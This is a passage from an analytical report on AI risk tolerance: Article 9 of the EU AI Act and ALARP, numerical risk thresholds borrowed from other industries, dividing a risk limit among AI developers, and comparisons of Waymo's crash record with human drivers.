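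Under paragraph 4, the provider must consider how the Act's requirements interact, so as to minimise risks while achieving "an appropriate balance" in implementing those requirements. For example, detailed records of the workers the detector missed would help to improve the detector but would intrude on those workers' privacy.

Paragraph 5 contains the main test, that each residual risk and the overall residual risk "is judged to be acceptable". It sets no criterion for acceptability and does not specify who judges it, although in practice the provider must judge first. It also requires the three kinds of measure described earlier. The provider must eliminate or reduce risks by design "in as far as technically feasible", but must add control measures and training only "where appropriate".

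Doing everything feasible is therefore not enough if the remaining risk is unacceptable. It also seems that a provider may have to reduce a risk it already considers acceptable if a better design is feasible.

Here Article 9 seems to go beyond ALARP. Making a vehicle slower is always technically feasible. If its top speed is 8 km/h, an engineer can limit it to 4, and then to 2. Taken literally, the design clause would require further reductions until the vehicle hardly moves. The second set of scanners is a less clear case, because a scanner is arguably a control measure, and a provider could argue that one with so little benefit is not "appropriate".

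### The argument over "as far as possible"

The Commission's 2021 draft was stricter, requiring providers to eliminate or reduce risks by design "as far as possible". Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act*, called this unworkable because a provider can always add another safeguard, so the rule sets no stopping point. They thought it would also defeat the Act's aim of keeping the burden on providers proportionate to the risk.

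One proposal is to judge the risk by reasonableness, as courts in common law countries do in negligence cases. Judges consider how likely the harm is, how severe it would be, what precautions cost, and how much the precautions would reduce the usefulness of the activity. For example, a speed limit of five kilometres an hour would save lives but make cars nearly useless. Courts rarely put exact numbers on these factors.

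Their main evidence comes from medical devices. ISO 14971, the risk management standard for such devices, had treated "as far as possible" as similar to ALARP, which let manufacturers consider cost. The Commission objected in 2010. ISO, working with the Commission, then clarified that in Europe manufacturers had to reduce all risks as far as possible "without there being room for economic considerations".

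The association of device certification bodies reported that the strict rule created uncertainty about when to stop reducing risk. Some consultants told manufacturers to put any economic considerations in a separate document. Fraser and Bello y Villarino conclude that the rule encouraged companies to conceal how they weighed costs, which is a poor basis for trust. The evidence is suggestive but limited. It shows that the industry disliked the rule and found a way around it in its paperwork, but not whether devices became safer, less safe or harder to obtain.

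In practice, manufacturers came to show that they had reduced risks as far as possible by following the "state of the art", which often means current good industry practice. Fraser and Bello y Villarino object that companies would then decide how much risk the public bears. They cite Google's announcement that it would "recalibrate" the level of AI risk it was willing to accept, to keep up with OpenAI.

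Fraser and Bello y Villarino acknowledge that reasonableness is also open to a serious objection. Providers are not judges, they must decide what is reasonable before the system is in use, and they save money if they resolve doubts in their own favour. A strict rule at least signals that regulators will not accept this. Fraser and Bello y Villarino reply that a reasonableness standard should give safety more weight than cost and resolve uncertainty in favour of caution. They suggest ALARP, which does both through its test of gross disproportion, and they want regulators and the people affected to help decide what is acceptable.

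EU lawmakers accepted some of the proposed changes and rejected others.

| | Commission's draft | Proposed amendment | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduction by design | "as far as possible" | "as far as technically feasible" (Parliament) | "in as far as technically feasible" |
| Residual risk | "judged acceptable" | "reasonably judged to be acceptable" (Parliament) | "judged to be acceptable" |
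| Only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce | No | Yes (Council) | Yes |
| Weighing measures against the system's benefits | No | Yes (Parliament) | No |
| Experts and outside stakeholders | No | "when relevant" (Parliament) | No |

### Does the final text mean ALARP?

Teichmann (2026), in *Risk, reasonableness, and residual harm under the EU AI Act*, argues that prohibited AI systems correspond to HSE's unacceptable band, high-risk systems to the middle band, and minimal-risk systems to the broadly acceptable one. On this reading, providers of high-risk systems would have to reduce risk until further reduction was grossly disproportionate. Teichmann relies on the Act's use of words such as "appropriate", "reasonably" and "balance", and on the general principle that EU law should not impose a greater burden than its aims require.

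This reading has the practical advantages of giving the design clause a stopping point and making the duty stricter as technology improves. If other providers have solved a problem in comparable systems, a provider who has not will find it hard to call the remaining risk acceptable.

The wording supports it less well. In 1949, Lord Justice Asquith contrasted what is reasonably practicable with what is physically possible, and "technically feasible" sounds much closer to "physically possible". EU lawmakers used "reasonably" in paragraphs 2 and 3, so they could have used it in the design clause. Parliament had also proposed the phrase "reasonably judged to be acceptable", but the lawmakers left out "reasonably".

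Fraser and Bello y Villarino favoured ALARP but did not think that "as far as technically feasible" already meant it. They wrote that the phrase would be workable only alongside the other references to reasonableness in Parliament's version, some of which are missing from the final text. *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* criticises the Act for lacking a risk-benefit analysis, which suggests that Article 9 does not plainly require one.

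Teichmann treats "as far as possible", which still appears in another article of the Act, as essentially another way of expressing ALARP. A further difficulty is that the Commission rejected this equation for medical devices in 2010. Lawmakers may have changed the wording to "technically feasible" because they wanted to leave the medical-device rule behind, but that does not mean they replaced it with gross disproportion. The word "acceptable" could equally accommodate an ordinary cost-benefit test, which is more lenient than ALARP.

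Even the medical-device rule has a limit. EU law now defines reducing risks "as far as possible" as reducing them without making the balance of benefit and risk worse. ISO's guidance gives the example of an electrosurgical unit, which uses electric current in operations. Lowering its power would reduce some risks, but below a certain level the unit would no longer work, so the manufacturer does not have to go that far. Manufacturers can therefore leave out a safeguard because of its effect on patients, but not because of its price.

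Under this rule, the warehouse operator might also not have to buy a second set of scanners, though for a different reason. Suppose the second set causes 1,000 extra false stops a year. At the earlier rate of one death per 10 million false stops, it would cause 0.0001 deaths a year and prevent 0.000099, so it would do slightly more harm than good. If it caused no extra stops, a rule that ignores cost would favour buying it, however small the reduction in risk.

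On balance, Article 9 leaves room for proportionality but does not clearly adopt ALARP. A cautious provider would justify leaving out a safeguard by its small effect or its side effects, not by price alone. A provider of an AI medical device has even less freedom. Paragraph 10 lets providers combine their Article 9 procedures with those under other EU laws, but it does not relax those laws.

### The draft European standard

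The draft EN 18228, *AI Risk Management*, could make these duties more concrete. It has separate provisions on setting criteria for individual residual risks, keeping those criteria up to date, and setting criteria for the overall residual risk. An annex covers the objective evidence behind the criteria, and the definitions include a recommendation to consult affected people when setting them.

The draft defines the state of the art partly as what people currently and generally accept as good practice, and adds that it need not include the latest research. This gives providers a usable reference point, but Fraser and Bello y Villarino's objection applies to it as well. If most of an industry tolerates a high risk, generally accepted practice may also tolerate it. HSE guards against this by not assuming that a practice is good because everyone follows it.

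The European standards bodies sent the draft out for formal comment on 7 May 2026 and expect to publish the standard on 30 March 2027, so it may still change. Providers that follow it will be legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirements of the Act only once the standard is final and the EU has cited it in its Official Journal.

The draft lets providers set the acceptable level of risk. One maker of a warehouse detector might therefore use a criterion based on gross disproportion, with a factor of 3 for workers, while a competitor might cap each worker's annual risk of death at a fixed level.

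## A numerical limit set in advance

A maker that caps each worker's annual risk of death at a fixed level does not have to value a life or choose a disproportion factor. It estimates the risk and adds safeguards until the estimate is below the cap. Workers can also see the cap and object if they think it is too high.

HSE calls this an equity-based criterion because it starts from the premise that everyone has an unconditional right to a certain level of protection. A comparison of costs and benefits does not guarantee that protection.

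*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives more practical arguments. A *risk threshold* is a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm, such as a maximum chance per year of an event that kills a given number of people. If the limit is fixed beforehand, a company cannot adjust it to suit its own risk estimate. If all companies use the same units, regulators can compare the companies, and each company can see whether it is spending too much on one danger and too little on another. Like ALARP, a limit leaves developers free to choose their safeguards.

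A company that cannot change the limit can still lower its estimate of the risk. Koessler and colleagues therefore suggest that regulators verify the estimates, or require companies to involve outside assessors and ask each about only one step on the way to a harm.

### Limits in other industries

The British figures below come from HSE's 2001 guidelines and the aviation figure from Koessler and colleagues. The nuclear figures come from Behrens and Özcan's *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, an International Center for Future Generations report that compares AI with four other industries.

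| Field | Event | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| British workplaces | Death of a given worker | 1 in 1,000 per year |
| British workplaces | Death of a given member of the public | 1 in 10,000 per year |
| British workplaces | Death of either, "broadly acceptable" level | 1 in 1,000,000 per year |
| US aviation | Failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing | 1 in 1,000,000,000 per flight hour |
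| US nuclear power | Damage to the reactor core | 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year |
| US nuclear power | Large release of radioactivity | 1 in 1,000,000 per reactor-year |

HSE first suggested the two upper British limits for nuclear power. They reflect international agreements and the activities that are hardest to control. The limit for the public is ten times stricter because other people impose the risk on them. HSE set the lower limit at one in a million per year because that is tiny compared with the average person's risk of dying from any cause, which is about 1 in 100 per year averaged over a lifetime. The risk of death from electricity is also about one in a million per year.

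American nuclear regulators compared nuclear power with coal, its main competitor, when they set their safety goals. Experts set the aviation limit by consensus, and *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) converts it into one catastrophic event in 114,155 years of continuous flight by a single plane. Less serious failures are allowed to happen more often. A compilation on the forum LessWrong, *upper bounds on tolerable risk*, lists severity bands in which failures must be about a hundred times rarer than those one band below.

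HSE admits that its upper limits "rarely bite". In 1999/2000 the risk of death was 1 in 12,984 for British workers in farming, forestry and related industries, and 1 in 21,438 in construction, both far below the limit of 1 in 1,000 for workers. In the warehouse, the AI detector alone leaves each worker with a risk of 1 in 10,000, so that limit would not by itself require any scanners. ALARP, which HSE applies below the limit, required the first set.

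### One death at a time, or many at once

The British limits in the table concern *individual risk*, the chance that a particular person dies in a year. *Societal risk* concerns events that kill many people at once. Suppose 10,000 people live near a chemical plant, and each has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance per year of dying because of it. That might mean small leaks that kill one resident every hundred years, or an explosion that kills all 10,000 once in a million years. The individual risk and the expected number of deaths, 0.01 a year, are the same in both cases, but most people would still want to know which one they faced.

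Regulators tell such cases apart with an *FN-curve*. It shows, for each number of deaths N, the frequency F of accidents that kill N or more people. The operator plots the curve for its plant, and the plant passes if the whole curve stays below a limit line.

HSE fixed one point on such a line: for a single major industrial site, an accident that kills 50 or more people is intolerable if it is likely more than once in 5,000 years. The figure goes back to a study of the industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames, whose risk ministers judged just tolerable after improvements. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which HSE has since withdrawn, extended the point to other sizes of accident by assuming that one ten times as large may happen a tenth as often. This gives:

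F(N) = 0.01 / N per year

Dutch nuclear regulation divides by the square of the number of deaths. In the same notation, its line is:

F(N) = 0.001 / N² per year

| Deaths in one accident | British line | Dutch line |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 100 or more | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 billion |

Both chemical plants lie exactly on the British line, so they rank equally by that standard. The Dutch line would allow the explosion that kills 10,000 only once in 100 billion years.

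The line is steeper partly because a disaster does harm beyond the deaths it causes. HSE mentions public outcry, political reaction and loss of confidence in the regulator. Koessler and colleagues add that estimates may be wrong, and that a larger margin is prudent where the harm is more serious and irreversible.

One argument against giving disasters extra weight is that a death is no worse for the victim when others die at the same time. A regulator who gives disasters extra weight may also spend money preventing them when the same money would have saved more people from ordinary accidents. The withdrawn guidance noted that research had questioned explicit extra weight for large accidents, and it treated the expected number of deaths as a better guide. The case for extra weight is strongest where society could not recover from the accident.

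### Proposals for AI

Koessler and colleagues do not want AI companies to release or withhold models simply by comparing an estimate with a limit. They consider current estimates too unreliable for that. They recommend three steps:

1. Define risk thresholds.
2. Use them to help set capability thresholds.
3. Rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding what to do with a model.

The second step requires a *risk model*, which traces how an AI model's abilities could lead to harm. The company looks for the level of ability at which the estimated risk would exceed the limit without added safeguards. Koessler and colleagues would also let regulators and companies use the limit directly, but only as one consideration among several. For example, if the estimated risk exceeded the limit, the company might have to notify its board or a regulator.

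A usable limit must also specify which harms count, where and over what period. A one-year limit might miss a biological weapon that takes three years to develop. For dangers that existed before AI, Koessler and colleagues prefer to limit the increase that AI causes. They prefer to state this increase in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

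Behrens and Özcan focus on who sets and enforces the limit. In nuclear power, food, pharmaceuticals and aviation, government agencies commonly define the acceptable risk, producers have to show that they meet it, and inspectors check. In AI, Behrens and Özcan found mostly voluntary commitments with loosely defined conditions. Experts seem to want something broader than either arrangement. Most of the 166 participants in the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) agreed that there should be several types of threshold and that neither companies nor governments should set them alone.

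Later proposals contain more numbers. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* gives the example of a 10% limit on the yearly chance that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. The example includes a probability and a period, but "damage" could mean anything from a short power cut to a destroyed power station, and the tolerable probability should surely differ between them.

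Companies' own documents tend to specify the severity of harm but not its probability. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one developer at 0% for quantified risk tolerance. The developer had described severe harm as thousands of deaths or injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but had not attached a probability to any specific risk. Two American state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, also define catastrophic risk by severity, as death or serious injury to more than 50 people or more than $1 billion in damage.

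Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, use $1 billion a year as a reference for the expected harm from AI-assisted cybercrime. They multiply the number of attacks by the chance of success and the harm per success, once with AI and once without, and take the difference. Starting from about $500 billion of cybercrime damage a year, they estimate that public access to a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview of April 2026 would add $67.9 billion. The developer would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of the public level to bring the added harm below $1 billion.

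Many of the inputs are the researchers' illustrative guesses, and the estimate does not subtract the harm that defenders prevent by using AI. It also adds up a year of mostly small crimes, whereas the $1 billion in SB 53 refers to a single incident. Still, the conclusion about public access is fairly robust within the model. If the baseline were $100 billion, the low end of its range, the added harm would still be almost $14 billion. Anterola and colleagues found too little evidence to propose a number for biological weapons.

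*Bounding the Black Box* (2026) proposes that a public process set a maximum failure rate for each high-risk use of AI before anyone certifies a system. No major jurisdiction has done this yet.

### Dividing one limit among developers

Most of these proposals address one company or one system at a time, but AIGI (2025), an AI governance group at the University of Oxford, points out that the risk society accepts is the total from all companies. If each of twenty models is allowed the whole tolerable risk, the total can be twenty times the tolerable level.

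Dividing a limit has a precedent in rocket launches. American regulators used to allow a risk of 30 in a million from each of three dangers: explosive debris, toxic release and blast. In 2016 they replaced these limits with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined, close to the previous total of 90 in a million.

Suppose a government decides that the chance of AI models helping someone to kill 1,000 or more people must stay below 1 in 10,000 per year. Koessler and colleagues report that a British limit for transporting dangerous substances treats accidents of this size as unacceptable at the same frequency. Five developers each have four models in service, and the government divides the limit equally:

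1/10,000 ÷ 5 = 1/50,000 per developer per year

1/50,000 ÷ 4 = 1/200,000 per model per year

Assuming that 20 people a year make a serious attempt at such an attack with the help of each model, what a developer must demonstrate depends on how much its model, without safeguards, would increase each attacker's chance of success.

| Model | Increase in chance of success per attempt | Yearly risk without safeguards | Attempts that safeguards may let through |
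|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 500,000 | All |
| Medium | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 40 |
| Strong | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 50 | 1 in 4,000 |

The developer of the weak model only has to show that the model is weak. To show with 95% confidence that its safeguards are good enough, the developer of the strong model would have to run about 12,000 realistic, independent test attacks without any succeeding. That developer could also restrict access. If only two attackers a year could reach the model, the safeguards could let through 1 attempt in 400 and still meet the limit.

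The calculation also gives a capability threshold, as Koessler and colleagues recommend. A model needs safeguards once it raises an attacker's chance of success by more than 1 in 4 million, because the added risk from 20 such attempts equals the model's share of the risk limit.

Dividing the limit raises difficulties. If a sixth developer enters the market, each share falls to 1 in 60,000, and models that only just met the old requirement no longer comply. The government could avoid this by holding part of the limit in reserve. Equal shares per model would also tempt developers to present several models as one.

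Attackers can choose between models, too. If all 400 of them moved to one strong model that just met its requirement, that model would use up the entire limit and the other nineteen none of it, so the total risk would not change. If they instead moved to an equally strong model outside the scheme, whose safeguards let 1 attempt in 100 through, the risk would be 1 in 250 per year, 40 times the limit. Google DeepMind similarly says in its safety framework, which Anterola and colleagues quote, that its measures will protect society effectively only if all relevant organisations provide similar protection.

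### Do the numbers transfer?

The allocation depends heavily on the overall risk limit. Koessler and colleagues cite a Swiss limit for fixed installations and tunnels under which an event that kills 1,000 people is unacceptable at a probability of 1 in a billion per year. This is 100,000 times stricter than the British transport limit. Under the Swiss limit, the strong model's safeguards could let through only 1 attempt in 400 million, and no feasible test could show that they met this requirement.

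Critics can reasonably object that such figures apply only to the industries that produced them. HSE partly agrees, warning that its limit for 50 deaths applies directly only to major industrial installations and may not suit a burst dam or a crush in a stadium. The tolerable level also depends on the benefits, and AI has no obvious equivalent of the comparison between nuclear power and coal. Maritime regulators borrowed a ratio of deaths to benefits from aviation, using company revenue to measure the benefits, but revenue would miss much of the value of a scientific discovery made with AI.

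Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that the classical methods assume engineers can identify in advance the ways a system may fail. That assumption holds much better for a reactor than for a general-purpose model. Whether anyone can estimate AI risk well enough is a separate question.

Mature industries do not rely on probabilities alone. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, reviewed five fields and found fixed requirements in all of them. An airliner must be able to climb after an engine fails at the worst moment of take-off, however unlikely that is. The US Navy's submarine safety programme does not accept probability estimates for certification, because nobody can verify them. A government that copied only these industries' numerical limits would leave out part of what makes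 them safe.

These are good reasons not to copy a societal limit from another industry, but they are weaker reasons to have no limit. A company that releases a model accepts some level of risk whether or not it writes the level down. *Bounding the Black Box* concedes that in areas such as emergency response, AI has no accident record to derive a limit from, and concludes that public deliberation still has to create a consensus.

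Individual limits transfer to AI more easily than societal limits, since it makes little difference to the victim whether a chemical plant or an AI system was the cause. Many regulators already use the figure of one in a million per year for individual risk, while their societal limits vary enormously. Individual limits apply even to human extinction, which would kill everyone, so its probability is part of each person's risk of death. A yearly chance of extinction above 1 in 10,000 would by itself exceed HSE's individual limit for the public, even without extra weight for the size of the disaster. *upper bounds on tolerable risk* argues that many people are nevertheless comfortable with far higher probabilities.

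### When one model serves a billion people

Suppose a model has a billion users, and each has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance per year of dying because of its mistakes. HSE would regard that risk as broadly acceptable for each user, but it amounts to 1,000 deaths a year. Keeping the total to one death a year would require an individual risk of 1 in a billion. HSE recognises in general terms that a low average risk to each person can add up to a total that society will not accept.

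A limit per hour of use does not solve this. If each user spent 100 hours a year with the model, and the model caused one death per billion hours, about 100 people would die each year. The rate would match the figure for aviation, but people would use the model for 100 billion hours a year.

The benefits also grow with the number of users. HSE observes that electricity kills people every year but saves many more, for example by running life-support machines. A thousand deaths might be tolerable if the model's medical advice prevented many thousands. Koessler and colleagues would consider such benefits when setting the limit, so that a company cannot use them later to excuse exceeding it.

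Scale also changes the pattern of accidents, because copies of a model share its faults. Suppose 10,000 warehouses like the one in the example use the same detector and scanners. In an ordinary year, when failures are independent, they have one death in total. Then a faulty update stops every detector working for a day. Workers step in front of vehicles about 274,000 times that day. The scanners miss 1 in 100 of them, and 1 in 100 of those misses is fatal, so about 27 workers die.

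A rare event of this kind would have little effect on whether a limit on individual risk was met, but an FN-curve would show it. The curve would also give the supplier a reason to use a different safeguard, which is to install the update in 100 warehouses first. If the supplier found the fault there within the day, the expected number of deaths would fall from 27 to about 0.3.

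## No worse than what the system replaces

A regulator can also compare a system with the person or machine it replaces, which avoids having to choose a numerical risk limit in advance. Under this approach, the system is tolerable if it causes no more harm than what it replaces. A driverless taxi, for example, would be compared with human drivers. The comparison takes into account the harm that the old system would go on causing if the new one were refused.

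### From French railways to the UN

In France, a new rail system must be "globally at least equivalent" in safety to comparable existing ones, where "globally" means overall. Ziosi and colleagues write that under this principle a maker may accept an adverse risk if it has reduced risk elsewhere by at least as much. A driverless metro could therefore have more accidents at the platform doors than existing metros if it had few enough collisions to make up for them.

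In 2017, the German transport ministry's ethics commission on automated driving asked for slightly more than parity with human drivers. It held that licensing automated vehicles is justifiable only if they promise less harm than human driving, which it called a "positive balance of risks".

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses a stricter comparison. Ministers must write safety principles that aim to make automated vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, a standard many drivers do not meet. The principles must also aim to make the roads safer than they would be without such vehicles.

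The UN has adopted similar wording. Its forum for vehicle rules approved the first global regulations for fully automated driving in June 2026, with support from China, the EU, Japan, the UK and the US, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The January 2026 draft required systems to be free from unreasonable safety risk and to perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

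The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the draft contained no explicit performance metrics. The proposed *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, listed in the vehicle rules database GlobalAutoRegs, would let manufacturers explain how they define a competent and careful driver. They could compare the system with a model of such a driver, or specify how such a driver behaves. The guidance does not rank the two methods, so two manufacturers could pass by comparing their cars with quite different hypothetical drivers.

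The rules take effect through two treaties. Under one, UN Regulation No. 185 will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the parties object within six months of 30 July 2026 (United Nations, 2026), so it cannot enter into force before the end of January 2027. The US belongs only to the other, which leaves each country to write its own rule. In October 2026 the American road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), was still submitting potential chapters on subjects such as safety cases and remote assistance to a UN working group (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

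### The crash record

NHTSA requires companies to report crashes involving driverless cars, but not how far the cars have driven. Only Waymo, a driverless taxi company, publishes its driverless mileage, so it is the only American operator whose crash rate outsiders can calculate.

By June 2026 Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo's *Safety Impact* compares their crashes, whoever was at fault, with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The human figures come from police records and exclude freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, because some streets are more dangerous than others.

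| Crashes | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Injury, pedestrian crash | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Injury, cyclist crash | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Injury, motorcycle crash | 43 | 8 | 82% |
| Injury, vehicles colliding at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
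| Injury, one vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| Injury, single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |

The difference is too large to be explained by chance, even with only three serious crashes. The 95% confidence interval for a count of 3 runs from about 0.6 to 8.8, which corresponds to a reduction of 85% to 99%. In an earlier, peer-reviewed Waymo study covering 56.7 million miles, the reduction in injury crashes between vehicles at intersections was 96%, with an interval of 87% to 99%.

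Waymo has a stake in these results, but independent researchers have reached a similar conclusion. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) presents a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research organisation. Its researchers reviewed the crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 68% fewer such crashes per mile than human drivers, and 81% fewer injury crashes.

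The results varied between cities. Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes was 76% lower in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and it was 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Streetsblog USA's *Waymo Surpasses the Way Too Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) suggests that the San Francisco figure may reflect inconsistencies in which crashes count as reportable. Waymo reports a 90% reduction in injury crashes in that city. The evidence is stronger for injuries than for minor crashes, because nobody knows exactly how many minor crashes human drivers leave unreported.

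Part of the reduction could come from how Waymo corrects for unreported crashes. It assumes that human drivers fail to report 32% of injury crashes and raises the human figure accordingly. Without this correction, the expected number of crashes would be about 696 instead of 1,024, and the reduction would be 74% instead of 82%.

Driverless cars also often travel with nobody inside to injure. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found no passenger in about 52% of the driverless crashes studied. Empty cars explained about 42% of the difference in how often somebody was hurt in crashes of driverless and human-driven cars. Waymo replies that its cars' airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes with a deployed airbag fell by about as much as injury crashes did.

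Waymo and IIHS both rely on the mileage that Waymo publishes, but Jang used a method that needs no mileage. In every rear-end crash between two cars, one hits the other, so human drivers as a group hit others as often as they are hit. In the more severe rear-end crashes, automated vehicles hit another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle hit them (95% confidence interval 5 to 23). Automated vehicles could also produce this pattern by braking abruptly and causing others to hit them, but Jang found no sign of this in how the vehicles were moving at impact.

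The data do not yet show whether Waymo's cars have more fatal crashes than human drivers. Waymo says it has driven too few miles for a statistical test, and it does not report deaths separately. Axios' *Car safety tech cuts crashes, insurance claims* (2026) gives a national rate of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles in 2025. At that rate, there would be about 3 deaths in 271.3 million miles. The national rate includes freeways and country roads, so it is only a rough guide to the areas where Waymo operates.

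Waymo also simulated fatal crashes that had happened in Chandler, Arizona. Its system avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Together with the fall in serious injuries, this makes fewer deaths likely. But the simulation covered only crashes involving human drivers, so it would not have revealed new kinds of fatal crash caused by driverless cars.

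### Which human?

Waymo compares its cars with all drivers in the area, including those who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. This baseline is right for predicting what happens if driverless cars replace a cross-section of traffic, but it may mislead a sober driver deciding whether to take a driverless taxi.

Suppose impaired drivers cover 2% of all miles and crash 20 times as often per mile as careful drivers. If the careful drivers' crash rate is 1, the average is:

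0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 20 = 1.38

A driverless car with a rate of 1.2 would be 13% safer than the average driver but 20% more dangerous than a careful one. It would have a positive balance of risks if it replaced average drivers, but it would not meet the British or UN standard. If only careful drivers switched to it, the number of crashes would rise.

Careful drivers are a more demanding baseline, but nobody records how many miles they drive, so their crash rate is hard to calculate. Waymo tests its system's reactions against a model of an unimpaired driver whose eyes are on the danger, but it has no comparable crash rate for such drivers. It would also like to compare its cars with taxi and ride-hailing drivers, but cannot find public data on their crashes and mileage across a wide range of outcomes.

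One study used a stricter baseline of recent human-driven models with modern driver assistance, though it did not limit the comparison to safer drivers. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises the study, which compared insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human-driven vehicles overall. Compared with the recent models, the reductions were 86% and 90%.

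Whether Waymo is compared with average or careful drivers hardly matters for serious crashes, because careful drivers would need about 19 times fewer such crashes per mile than average drivers to match its record. The choice could easily decide whether a system only slightly better than the average driver counts as no worse than the drivers it replaces.

Some critics consider any such baseline too lenient. Streetsblog USA's headline calls the human bar "way too low". An estimated 36,640 people died on American roads in 2025, about 1 in 9,300 of the population. That is slightly above HSE's limit of 1 in 10,000 for the public, so a fleet exactly as safe as American drivers could expose people to a risk that HSE would not tolerate from a factory.

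The baseline also changes over time. American road deaths fell by 6.7% in 2025, and Axios reports that cars with automatic emergency braking had a 13% lower rate of property damage claims. If the rules compare new driverless cars with current traffic, the test will get stricter as ordinary cars improve, while a baseline fixed in 2026 would become too easy to meet.

### When the total falls but some people lose

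A system can reduce total harm and still make some people less safe. In the following hypothetical city, both driverless systems cause fewer deaths than human drivers.

| Deaths per year | Human drivers | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in vehicles | 80 | 40 | 30 |
| Pedestrians and cyclists | 20 | 10 | 40 |
| Total | 100 | 50 | 70 |

System B would pass a test based only on total deaths, although it doubles the number of pedestrians and cyclists killed. Pedestrians and cyclists might reasonably object that more of them would die so that passengers could be safer. Comparing deaths separately for each group would rule out System B. But a rule that no group may be worse off, however slightly, could also block a system that saves hundreds of people and puts a few others at a little more risk.

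Waymo's data show no such shift. Pedestrian, cyclist and motorcycle crashes make up about 13% of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about 20% of the injury crashes expected from human drivers. All three types have also become much rarer.

The mix of crashes has changed in other ways. Rear-end crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes but only about a sixth of those in the human benchmark. Waymo still has 48% fewer of them per mile, and their share is larger only because other crashes have fallen even more. Jang found that single-vehicle crashes and crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path make up a smaller share of crashes for driverless vehicles than for human-driven ones.

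Some conditions may be harder for automated vehicles than for people. Jang cites a 2024 study by Abdel-Aty and Ding, which matched 2,100 crashes involving automated or driver-assisted vehicles with 35,113 crashes involving human-driven ones. Automated vehicles did better in most situations, but crashed 5.25 times as often at dawn or dusk and 1.98 times as often when turning. The study combined driverless cars with cars that need a human driver, so these ratios may not apply to today's driverless taxis.

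Automated vehicles can also cause harm in ways that a human driver rarely would. In San Francisco in 2023, a Cruise taxi dragged a pedestrian after another car had knocked her into its path. Comparisons with human drivers may also miss some crashes. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*, a review of 78 crashes serious enough to cause an injury or deploy an airbag, describes an SUV whose driver tried to get around a Waymo on a freeway. The SUV hit a pickup truck, which went through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Waymo leaves out crashes in which nothing touches its car, because police data on human drivers also omit them. This keeps the comparison fair, but it could hide crashes that automated vehicles cause by confusing the people around them.

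### Is a better average enough?

Philip Koopman, an automated vehicle safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that being no worse than what a system replaces is not enough. In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), he and the law professor William Widen propose that safety should include legal and ethical constraints as well as a low overall risk.

Part of Koopman's case concerns negligence. A human driver who runs a red light and kills someone cannot defend themselves by pointing to twenty years without an accident. Koopman thinks the company behind a computer driver should have the same duty of care on every journey, however many crashes its fleet has prevented elsewhere. He also objects to shifting risk onto vulnerable road users and to leaving a known defect unfixed because average safety is still good.

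The usual reply is that delay leads to deaths. Waymo cites a study by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, which modelled the release of driverless cars under various assumptions. It found that releasing cars only slightly safer than human drivers could prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. *Waymo's Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%, New Data Shows* reports a similar argument from the physician Jonathan Slotkin, who wants policymakers to plan for more autonomous vehicles but also wants independent checks of the data.

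The argument depends on how early release affects later progress. Suppose driverless cars could replace a tenth of American driving, which accounts for about 3,664 deaths a year. Cars that are 10% safer would save about 366 lives a year, or 1,832 over five years. If cars that are 90% safer will arrive after five years whether or not the first ones are released, releasing the first ones now is clearly better.

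If a series of bad crashes turned the public against driverless cars and delayed better ones, about 2,931 more people would die for each year of delay. A delay of seven and a half months would cancel the benefit of early release. But early release could also make better cars available sooner, because companies learn from driving on real roads.

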